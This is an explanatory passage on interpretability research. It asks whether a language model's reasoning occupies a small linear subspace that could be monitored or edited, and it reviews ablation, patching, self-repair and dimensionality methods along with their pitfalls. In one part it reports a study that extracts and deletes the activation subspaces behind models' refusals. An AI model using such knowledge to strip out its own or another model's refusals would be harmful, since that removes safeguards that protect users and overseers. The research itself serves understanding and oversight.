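# Is a Neural Network's Reasoning a Compact, Separable Subspace That Can Be Monitored or Steered?

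## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It computes each piece through a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Any reasoning it does, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises or combining two stored facts into a third, happens in these same operations. Some researchers suspect that this reasoning occupies a small, identifiable part of the network's internal activity, separate from the parts that handle grammar, stored facts and the choice of output words. "Part" here means a few directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, and these directions need not match any particular group of artificial neurons.

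If the hypothesis holds, developers could follow a model's reasoning, including the growing share that models never write down, by monitoring a few numbers. They could also block or correct a line of reasoning by changing those numbers, without affecting the model's knowledge or fluency.

### How a transformer carries a vector

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) reports a subspace for logic of one or two dimensions in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Each token's vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3,840 numbers and 48 layers in Gemma-4-12B.

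Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both compute an update and add it to the incoming vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is the activation there. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

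Layers add to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. In a standard transformer, later layers have no other source of information about the text. If an early layer computes that an argument is invalid and a late layer uses that result, the activations between them must contain it, which is why so many experiments intervene on the residual stream.

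### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. How far an activation extends along a direction is given by their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when every feature corresponds to a direction in this way. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation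 is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the last step from features to activation has to be linear. That networks represent features linearly is a working assumption supported by a good deal of evidence. Nonlinear representations are possible, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks would find them inefficient.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present together, but when each feature was rare, it represented more of them, using directions that were no longer at right angles to one another. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint activity in neighbouring features.

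Superposition complicates the idea of a clean reasoning subspace. If a reasoning direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the direction for an unrelated feature, deleting the reasoning direction shortens the other feature by only half a percent, which is probably harmless. But keeping only the reasoning direction still preserves a tenth of the other feature, which later layers may amplify. A subspace labeled "logic" can therefore contain small components of many other features.

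### Keeping and deleting a subspace

A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line and two give a plane, and the number of independent directions is the subspace's rank. For the formula, take k directions of length one at right angles to each other and write them as the columns of a matrix U. For any vector v, the product UUᵀv is then the part of v that lies in the subspace, its projection. Kean and Boix-Adsera measure from an average activation μ, computed on neutral text, and use two operations on an activation h:

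Retention: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Ablation: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Retention keeps what lies in the subspace and sets everything else to its average, and ablation does the opposite.

For example, let h = (11, 6, 4) and μ = (1, 1, 1), and let the subspace be the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The deviation from average is h − μ = (10, 5, 3). Its dot product with u is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so the part inside the subspace is 10 × u = (6, 8, 0), and the part outside is (4, −3, 3). Retention therefore gives (7, 9, 1) and ablation gives (5, −2, 4). Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of its input with u. It computes 11.4 from both the original and the retained activation, so retention doesn't change its output. From the ablated activation it computes 1.4, the same as from the average, so ablation removes everything specific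 to this input from the layer's output.

Adding a second direction, (0, 0, 1), raises the rank to two. Retention then gives (7, 9, 4) and ablation gives (5, −2, 1). In the experiments, U has 4,096 or 3,840 rows. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply the operation at every token position of one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

### Five claims in one

"Reasoning is a compact, separable subspace" bundles together several claims that can fail one at a time.

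- A few dimensions suffice. With everything outside a small subspace set to its average, the model still reasons about as well as before.
- Reasoning needs those dimensions. Deleting them brings performance down to chance. This fails if the network holds the same information a second time somewhere else.
- Other abilities do not need them. The same deletion leaves recall, grammar and general text prediction alone.
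- The same dimensions serve many kinds of reasoning, and not just the task that an experimenter used to find them.
- People can read or change them without side effects. A monitor would have to work on text unlike its training data, and an edit would have to alter the reasoning and nothing else.

Sufficiency is the easiest of these to satisfy, and a low rank can simply reflect how few answers or conditions a task has. If a task has two permitted answers, one dimension is enough to tell them apart shortly before the output, however complex the computation that produced the answer. In neuroscience, *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) similarly points out that the number of distinct conditions in a task limits the dimensionality of the average responses, so simple tasks yield low-dimensional activity however many neurons one records. We therefore can't infer from a rank of two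 on one narrow task what rank a varied set of problems would need.

The requirement that the subspace serve many kinds of reasoning can also conflict with the requirement that removing it leave other abilities intact. Multiplication involves intermediate steps, and so does answering a factual question by first recalling another fact. The experimenter chooses whether to count these tasks as reasoning or as other abilities, and that choice can determine whether the subspace counts as separable.

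### Which reasoning?

The word "reasoning" covers at least three different activities in these experiments. One is single-step logical inference, which Kean and Boix-Adsera tested. The model is given a short argument, such as "If the lamp is old, then it is green. The lamp is green. Therefore the lamp is old", and asked whether the conclusion follows. Here it does not, because new lamps may be green too.

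Another is silent multi-step recall or arithmetic. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, a model has to identify Norway before it can identify the krone. It can do this without writing "Norway", in which case the intermediate step exists only in the activations.

In long written reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes out many steps before its answer. The text serves as memory because the model reads its earlier steps back in. Kean and Boix-Adsera switched this mode off in both of their models, arguing that a single conditional inference is an atomic component of reasoning. They leave open whether the successive steps of a long argument would reuse one subspace, use a new one each time, or depend on several interacting subspaces.

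A result about one of these activities may not hold for another. A subspace that determines whether a model judges a two-premise argument valid might play no part in reaching the answer "Norway", and identifying the subspace used for either task would not show where the model represents its plan for a twenty-step proof.

### Three rival pictures

Neuroscientists have long argued over the same question about the brain. Kean and Boix-Adsera use three positions from that debate as the possible answers for language models.

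Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, argues that some brain regions are specialised for particular mental functions. The evidence comes mostly from functional MRI, which measures local blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Several small regions of cortex each respond about twice as strongly to one category (faces, places or bodies) as to anything else. Another region responds when people think about what someone else is thinking, which matters most here because it extends specialisation from perception to something abstract. Kanwisher limits the claim to "at least a few" functions, and a screen of 20 object categories found no specialised regions beyond those for faces, places and bodies. Kanwisher also treats specialisation as a matter of degree and grants that no complex process happens in a single area.

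Kanwisher also distinguishes a region that responds to faces more than other regions do from one that responds to faces more than to other things. The first may respond just as much to houses, so calling a region specialised requires comparing its response across many functions. Similarly, showing that a subspace is specialised for logic requires showing that it does little else, not just that logic is easiest to find there. If a language model has a specialised core for reasoning, deleting that core should ruin reasoning and little else.

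The second picture is of a shared resource that many abilities draw on. It comes mainly from the neuroscientist John Duncan's work on the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active in almost any difficult task. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes nine patches of cortex in this system. The exact pattern of activity within them varies with the kind of demand, but the overlap is strong. Duncan proposes that the network assembles sub-tasks into a structured mental program and reorganises as each step gives way to the next. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the J-space, which Anthropic described in July 2026 as a kind of shared workspace. A shared workspace could well be compact, but deleting it should damage many demanding abilities together.

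Fusi, Miller and Rigotti hold the third view, mixed high-dimensional coding. They start from the observation that training a monkey on a demanding task engages roughly 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex. If each cell had only one function, the monkey could learn only two or three tasks before using up its prefrontal cortex. They conclude that many cells respond to combinations of variables, a property they call mixed selectivity, and argue that this mixing is useful.

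Their argument rests on simple mathematics. Suppose an animal must press the left lever when a sound is loud or a picture is bright, but the right lever when both or neither holds. One neuron tracks loudness, a, and another tracks brightness, b, each as 0 or 1. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can sort the four cases correctly. If a third neuron fires only when the sound is loud and the picture is bright, its activity is ab, and the sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. This mixed neuron adds a dimension that lets even a very simple readout solve the task. The gain grows quickly as tasks become more complex. For two variables with ten values each, by Fusi and colleagues' formula, specialised neurons can span at most 19 dimensions and mixed ones up to 100, and the number of distinctions a linear readout can make rises exponentially with the dimension.

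If language models work this way, no small fixed subspace should suffice across varied problems, and the rank needed for reasoning should rise as the problems become more diverse. Later evidence from brains supports this picture. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* found that neurons fall into clean functional categories in only a few regions, all in primary sensory areas, and that dimensionality is higher in cognitive regions. But Fusi and colleagues also see a use for compression. A readout trained on few examples generalises better from fewer dimensions, so they think the brain has to discard irrelevant factors and then expand the rest into more dimensions.

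The three pictures can overlap. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned people individually and found that Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, contains language-specific subregions with general-purpose ones around them. Mixed neurons also do not rule out separate subspaces. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and scored how selectively they could damage each task in a pair while sparing the other. In one type of network, deleting the neurons most associated with each task scored 0.00. Deleting subspaces found by rotating the axes scored 0.37, or 0.47 when the axes did not have to be at right angles. Networks whose individual neurons specialised reached about 0.6 to 0.7, so the separation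 between subspaces was real but weaker. Looking at single neurons therefore cannot settle which picture fits a language model.

### Formal reasoning in the brain

The idea of looking for a logic subspace came partly from brain imaging by some of the same researchers. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults (17 to 23 per task) and compared hard syllogisms with easy ones. The easy ones had the form "if A then B; A; so B", and the hard ones had the form "if A then B; not B; so not A". Both require reading much the same sentences, so the difference in activity should reflect deduction. The brain's language network showed almost no difference (an estimated −0.04, compared with 1.55 for reading sentences rather than strings of nonwords). The multiple-demand network showed no reliable difference either, although it responded strongly when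 people inferred rules from lists of numbers or solved visual matrix puzzles. Other frontal and parietal areas did respond more to the hard syllogisms.

Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, caused by strokes or other brain damage. One worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, and both scored well above average for their age on matrix puzzles. This is good evidence that these kinds of reasoning can survive without intact language, though it comes from only two patients. Neither could attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal, so the evidence on deduction itself comes from imaging. Imaging shows that an area is active during a task, but not whether the task depends on it.

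An earlier preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025), describes a network of frontal areas distinct from the multiple-demand network and from the networks for language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. This frontal network responds during deduction, induction and matrix puzzles. Induction therefore engages both it and the multiple-demand network, so a specialised core and a shared resource appear to work together in the same task.

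Kean and Boix-Adsera present their logic subspace as similar to this human network. The human network also responds when people multiply and divide, but deleting the logic subspace left the two language models' multiplication largely intact. If the models do have a core for logic, it looks narrower than the human one, though brain scans and deletions measure different things.

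## What a test of separability can and cannot prove

A retention test checks whether a few dimensions are enough for reasoning, and an ablation test checks whether deleting them reduces the model to guessing. A subspace can pass both tests even if the reasoning happens elsewhere, and one that does matter can fail either of them. Most of the reasons are simple linear algebra and can be shown with networks of two or three numbers.

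### Carrying a result is not computing it

For example, a network might have to decide whether exactly one of two statements is true. The statements' truth values are a and b, each 0 or 1, and the answer is r = a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The lever task with sounds and pictures uses the same rule. At a late layer the activation is (a, b, r), and the output depends only on the third number: "yes" if it is above 0.5, "no" if it is below, and a guess if it is exactly 0.5. Each of the three numbers averages 0.5 over the four possible inputs.

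For a = 1 and b = 0, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Keeping only the third direction gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the answer is still right. Ablating that direction gives (1, 0, 0.5), and the network's answer is no better than chance. The same happens for the other three inputs, so one direction looks both sufficient and necessary for XOR. But an earlier block computed XOR, and from this layer on, the direction only carries the result to the output.

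One layer earlier the activation is (a, b, 0), and the next block computes r = a + b − 2ab. Retaining only a sets b to 0.5, so r = a + 0.5 − a = 0.5 whatever a is, and accuracy is at chance. The best single directions, along a + b or a − b, give the right answer three times out of four on average. Full accuracy needs both dimensions, so the rank of the "XOR subspace" falls from two to one between neighbouring layers, even though the network solves only one problem. The logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found also loses rank in later layers, possibly for the same reason.

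Ablation alone would not show that the computation uses two dimensions, because deleting only *a* at the earlier layer already reduces the network to guessing. To find the computation, an experimenter has to test several layers and look for the step that turns its inputs into the result.

A subspace extracted from a real model can also mix a judgement with its verdict. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how open models refuse requests. They wrote matched prompts for five kinds of refusal, such as copyright and deception, and extracted a subspace for each kind from the difference between prompts that led to refusal and prompts that led to compliance. The five subspaces looked very similar, but much of the similarity came from directions that tracked the final decision, measured as the gap in log-probability between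 the two answers. After Sharma and colleagues projected out the two directions most correlated with that gap, the overlaps between categories ranged from low to high. A subspace fitted to a model's judgements of validity could likewise consist largely of directions that track the verdict.

### Patching can open a route that the model does not use

Many experimenters patch a direction instead of keeping or deleting it. They run the model on two inputs, A and B, and copy A's share of the direction v into B's activation:

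h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

If the model then answers B as if it were A, the direction seems to hold the information that distinguishes them.

That inference fails in a simple case where the activation is h = (x, 0) and the output is the second number, so the output is always 0. The activations at x = 1 and x = −1 have dot products 1/√2 and −1/√2 with the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v from x = 1 into x = −1 therefore adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1, although patching along either axis alone would leave it at 0. This happens because v combines the first number, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but never varies.

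Retention has the same weakness. The average activation over x = 1 and x = −1 is (0, 0), so retaining v turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, −0.5). The output now varies with x, although it does not in the intact network.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes such a direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Paul went to the market, and Paul gave the apples to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Anna". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 contributes almost nothing to the task.

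Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside that block so that patching along it would change the answer. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's log-odds preference for the right name, whereas patching the block's entire activation slightly increased that preference, by 8%. The block has 3,072 internal dimensions but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. When they removed the part of their direction that lay in those inert dimensions, the effect shrank to 13.5%. They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed in a block that has learned nothing.

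A direction in the residual stream after the same layer kept much more of its effect. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and patching it without the part that has no effect on the name-picking heads still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Since no signal can bypass the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there and then checking which components write to the direction and which use it. Kean and Boix-Adsera also edit the residual stream, which lowers the risk of this error in their results but doesn't remove it.

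In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these directions are illusions. They defend distributed alignment search, which some of them had developed and which Makelov and colleagues used to train their directions. They begin with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had built. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the third number determines the output. But the direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5 along the whole direction but 1.8 along the effective part alone, so a good direction loses 80% of its effect in the test that was supposed to expose bad ones.

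Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher values, including about 85% for a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds because several components may contribute to the same answer, and three contributions of that size together would flip it. Wu and colleagues' objection to a separate experiment on factual recall is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may simply make the model give the other prompt's answer and not work for any other fact.

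The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The reply shows that no simple geometric check can separate sound directions from spurious ones. It makes a weaker case for relying on patching alone, because we learn little about trained weights from an effect that we can also get with random ones.

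### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model represents the validity of an argument along a unit vector u and some recalled fact along a unit vector w, and that the two are 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. Ablating u turns w into w − 0.5u, whose squared length is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This removes a quarter of the variance of a signal that plays no part in logic. Recall might suffer, or it might not if later layers need only the sign of that signal. Damage to another ability therefore does not prove that it shares a computation with reasoning, and the two directions may overlap even when ablation causes no damage.

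Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages 0 and has a variance of about 1/d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and deleting one random direction removes on average 0.02% of another's variance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to judge the cosines between the outputs of neighbouring layers, which average about −0.2. For random vectors, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from 0.

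But activations are concentrated in a small part of the space rather than spread randomly through it. Patrawala and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using pairs of outputs sampled independently from each layer's actual outputs. Against that baseline, the typical cosine they had found was only about three standard deviations from the mean.

The most common control in the field compares deleting the fitted subspace with deleting a random one. Deleting two random dimensions out of 4,096 removes on average 0.05% of an activation's variance, so deleting nearly any fitted subspace will do more damage. A fairer comparison subspace would account for as much of the variance of real activations as the fitted one does.

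Sharma and colleagues measured both overlap and side effects. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. It is 0 for subspaces at right angles, 1 for identical ones, and 0.25 in the 60-degree example. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace for one kind of refusal often shifted the model's decisions on other kinds about as much as on that kind. The effects depended on which subspace was deleted, although the score for a pair is the same either way. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests had broad effects, while deleting the one for harmful requests had more local ones. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap had strong effects. How close a subspace lay to the final decision helped predict the effects that overlap did not. An experimenter can use angles to decide where to look for side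 effects, but still has to measure them.

Even a measured difference in side effects can mislead. If deleting a subspace ruins logic but leaves recall intact, recall may depend on the subspace just as much but be more robust to damage of any kind. Neuroscientists guard against this error with a double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues adopt as their standard for neural networks. Here it would require a second deletion that ruins recall but leaves logic intact, because a general difference in fragility cannot produce both results.

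### More than one explanation can fit

A retention test can also pass far too many subspaces. Suppose a layer stores its result twice, as (r, r), and the output is "yes" if the two numbers add up to more than 1 and "no" if they add up to less. Retaining only the first number gives (r, 0.5), which still produces the right answer, and so does retaining only the second. Every direction passes except (1, −1)/√2, along which the activation never varies. Ablation is much more selective here. If we delete the first number, the answer is still right because the second remains. Only deleting (1, 1)/√2 removes both copies, and the output is then no better than a guess.

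In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively to see how bad this problem gets. They trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network is small enough for a computer to list every possible explanation of a given kind. They tried two strategies that researchers use on large models.

One strategy is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such parts with perfect accuracy, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations. The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for activations that could represent its variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings, some for each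 algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, since they describe different intermediate steps or locate the same step in different parts of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count significantly, at least up to four gates, which gives some reason to expect that varied tasks also narrow down the explanations of a language model. Méloux and colleagues grant that their networks differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem of having many explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

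Each of these explanations used a simple correspondence between activations and logic values. A more flexible correspondence can make almost any explanation fit. Suppose a layer only numbers the combinations of its two inputs: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). If an experimenter may relabel these numbers freely, 2 and 3 can become "yes" and 1 and 4 "no", and the layer appears to have computed XOR. Free relabeling can produce all 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, while a single cut-off on the number line can produce only eight, which do not include XOR.

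Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this into a theorem about causal abstraction, the framework behind the strategy that starts from an algorithm. An algorithm abstracts a network if some map links its variables to parts of the network's activations, so that interventions on both have matching effects. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible map of each layer, however complicated, and consider interventions that swap in values which other inputs would produce. They prove that any algorithm then abstracts any network, given five assumptions:

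- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- Some division of the network's neurons matches the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

These requirements are fairly mild. If we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different activations. The requirement that every output be reachable can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large compared with the activation's dimension, but Sutter and colleagues note that language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

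The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be found, but finding one was easy in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of four sizes on the same kind of name-completion task as in GPT-2. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet a trained nonlinear map perfectly aligned a sensible algorithm for the task with models of all four sizes while their weights were still random. Those untrained models could not do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation.

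Two further results are more encouraging. The alignment broke down when the test sentences had different names from those used to fit the map. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. Their alignment roughly tracked the model's ability, although they sometimes scored higher than the model did.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma because a test that allows arbitrary nonlinear maps proves nothing, while one that allows only linear maps misses whatever a network stores in nonlinear form. Linearity is part of the subspace hypothesis, and requiring a linear subspace of low rank greatly limits this flexibility. But even a single direction in 4,096 dimensions has thousands of adjustable numbers and can overfit a small set of sentences. Anthropic's J-space consists of sparse combinations of directions, so it is not a linear subspace, but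 the method fixes those directions in advance, which leaves far less freedom than a trained nonlinear map.

### Networks compensate for damage

Deletion can also make an important component look useless. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal model of how this happens. As a numerical illustration, a component normally outputs x = 1, and a backup adds 0 when x has its normal value and 1 otherwise. The total is 1 + 0 = 1 in the intact network and 0 + 1 = 1 after the deletion, so removing the component doesn't change the total, even though the component produced all of it in the intact network.

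McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family partly compensated when they disrupted one of its attention layers. They replaced the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured how strongly the model still favoured its original answer to a factual question. When the disrupted layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, and the rest from late feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the model's preference for the leading answer and now did so less. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

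Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later studied the effect in finer detail and on ordinary text by deleting single attention heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found repair for many heads, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and more than make up for the loss on another.

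Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without a backup component, because a transformer rescales its activation to a standard size before the output. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter deletes the first number, the length falls to 4 and the second number becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8. Ablating a subspace can likewise strengthen the signals that remain, and the effect is larger when the subspace accounts for more of the activation.

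Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been deleted. This pattern is absent early in training and grows stronger as training continues. It does not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Their interventions indicate that a layer adjusts its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution. The affected families include Gemma and Qwen2, which are related to the two models in which Kean and Boix-Adsera found their logic subspace. A direction that is prominent at one layer may therefore be a signal that the next layer partly cancels.

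It is uncertain how far these findings apply to subspaces. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda deleted the outputs of layers or heads, which left the rest of the residual stream available to later layers. When a subspace of the residual stream is ablated at every position, later layers can repair the loss only from information in other directions. In the XOR example, a and b are still present after r is deleted, so a later block could recompute r from them.

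Self-repair makes a necessary subspace look dispensable. Deletion can also exaggerate a subspace's importance, because it creates activations that never occur in normal use, and later layers may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Retention changes the activations even more, since it sets nearly every dimension to its average. If performance falls to chance after ablation, that is good evidence that the subspace is necessary only if deletions of similar size elsewhere do no comparable harm.

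### Controls for a convincing test

No single control deals with all of these problems, but a combination of five would exclude most of them.

- Random subspaces of equal rank show how much damage any deletion does. They should include subspaces that account for as much variance as the fitted one. It also helps to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, since a method that succeeds there is reporting on itself.
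- Held-out tasks show whether the subspace serves reasoning or just one kind of sentence. New names in an old template are the minimum. A subspace fitted to "if–then" arguments should also be tested, without refitting, on arguments with "all" and "some", or on problems that are not verbal puzzles at all.
- Changed answer formats separate the judgement from the output word. An experimenter can ask whether an argument is invalid instead of valid, so that "yes" and "no" trade places. A direction for the word "yes" will then flip, while a direction for validity will not.
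- Several training seeds, meaning different random starting points, show whether a result is an accident. Repeating the search for the subspace is cheap. Retraining the network is a more informative check but an expensive one, and for large models a comparison across independently trained models may have to stand in for it.
- Retention and ablation belong together, at several layers, because each combination of outcomes has a different meaning.

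| Retaining only the subspace | Ablating the subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy survives | Accuracy falls to chance | Later layers need what the subspace carries and have no substitute, though it may carry only the finished result |
| Accuracy survives | Accuracy survives | The network holds a second copy or repairs the loss |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls to chance | The subspace is one part of a larger set, like a alone before the XOR step |
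| Accuracy falls | Accuracy survives | The subspace plays no part, or a small part that self-repair hides |

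## Reading reasoning from activations

The least invasive way to look for a reasoning subspace is to record a model's activations while it reasons, without changing them. Researchers can then estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from them. Both methods can produce impressive results that have little to do with reasoning.

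### Counting dimensions

Activations vary more along some directions than others. The eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio, which *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines for activations and for weights, condenses the eigenvalues into one number:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

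If the variance is equal along k directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is k. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 add up to 10, and their squares add up to 66, so the ratio is 10²/66, or about 1.5. It is close to 1 because most of the variance lies along one of the three directions.

The other directions can still matter when the ratio is low, because later layers may depend on any of them. For example, if one direction has a variance of 100 and a thousand others have a variance of 0.1 each, the ratio is 200²/10,010, or about 4, but the thousand weak directions hold half of the total variance.

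The choice of text alone can also make the measured dimension low. Twenty prompts with one activation each give twenty points, which span at most 19 dimensions around their average, whatever the model. Adding more prompts doesn't raise the dimension much if they are alike. The activations from a thousand prompts that differ only in three true-or-false entries may span just three dimensions.

A claim that reasoning is low-dimensional therefore needs a comparison with ordinary text of the same amount and length. *In Machina N400* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a different question, how the small model Phi-2 processes sentences that violate expected meaning. The participation ratio for these sentences exceeded that for matched normal sentences by at most 1.9 dimensions, in layer 5, and the gap had closed by layer 12. Measuring only the sentences with violations would have given a dimension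 that applies to sentences in general.

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about low-dimensional reasoning. They gave questions from the "Other" section of MMLU, a large exam benchmark, to models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at each layer for every generated token, then estimated the dimension of the resulting path. This dimension fell in deeper layers, often to below ten. The vectors that the same models assign to single tokens had a dimension close to the full width of the model.

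Their estimator uses each point's 20 nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the path spreads in locally. This local dimension differs from the rank of a subspace. For example, consider a curve with the 100 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t, sin 50t. Its local dimension is 1, because t alone fixes the position on the curve. But over a full turn all 100 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100. A path with fewer than ten local dimensions may likewise span hundreds of directions, in which case no small subspace would contain it.

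The dimension also rose as Ma, Luo and colleagues added more of the benchmark's 13 question types, as expected if narrow prompts explain part of the low values. Models with lower dimensions did not reliably reason better. A score combining the dimension with two other measures ranked models much as benchmarks do, with correlations above 0.9. But both of those other measures tend to grow with a model's width, and wider models usually do better on benchmarks.

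The controls are the weakest part of the study. Ma, Luo and colleagues replaced the questions with "non-cognitive or weakly structured prompts" and state that the compact paths did not reappear, but give no numbers. They also shuffled the order of the tokens within each path, but shuffling recorded activations cannot change the estimate, because distances between neighbours don't depend on order. This control could have been informative only if they had rerun the models on shuffled text.

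### Results that fade after use

A single number for a whole solution doesn't show what happens from step to step. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked individual intermediate results while a model wrote out its reasoning. The model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations, in a fixed order and layout. It answered 99.2% correctly with written reasoning and 59% without.

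For each operation, Chun and colleagues sorted the 256 activations by whether the result was true or false, then measured how easily the two groups could be separated. A probe can mislead here because its thousands of adjustable numbers let it fit 256 points under almost any labelling, and even its results on new examples depend on the training method. They therefore also measured manifold capacity, which requires no training. Capacity is 2/N\*, where N\* is the number of dimensions a random subspace needs before a flat boundary can separate the groups. If the labels were unrelated to the positions of the 256 points, N\* would be about 128, for a capacity of 0.016. An N\* of 20 gives a capacity of 0.1.

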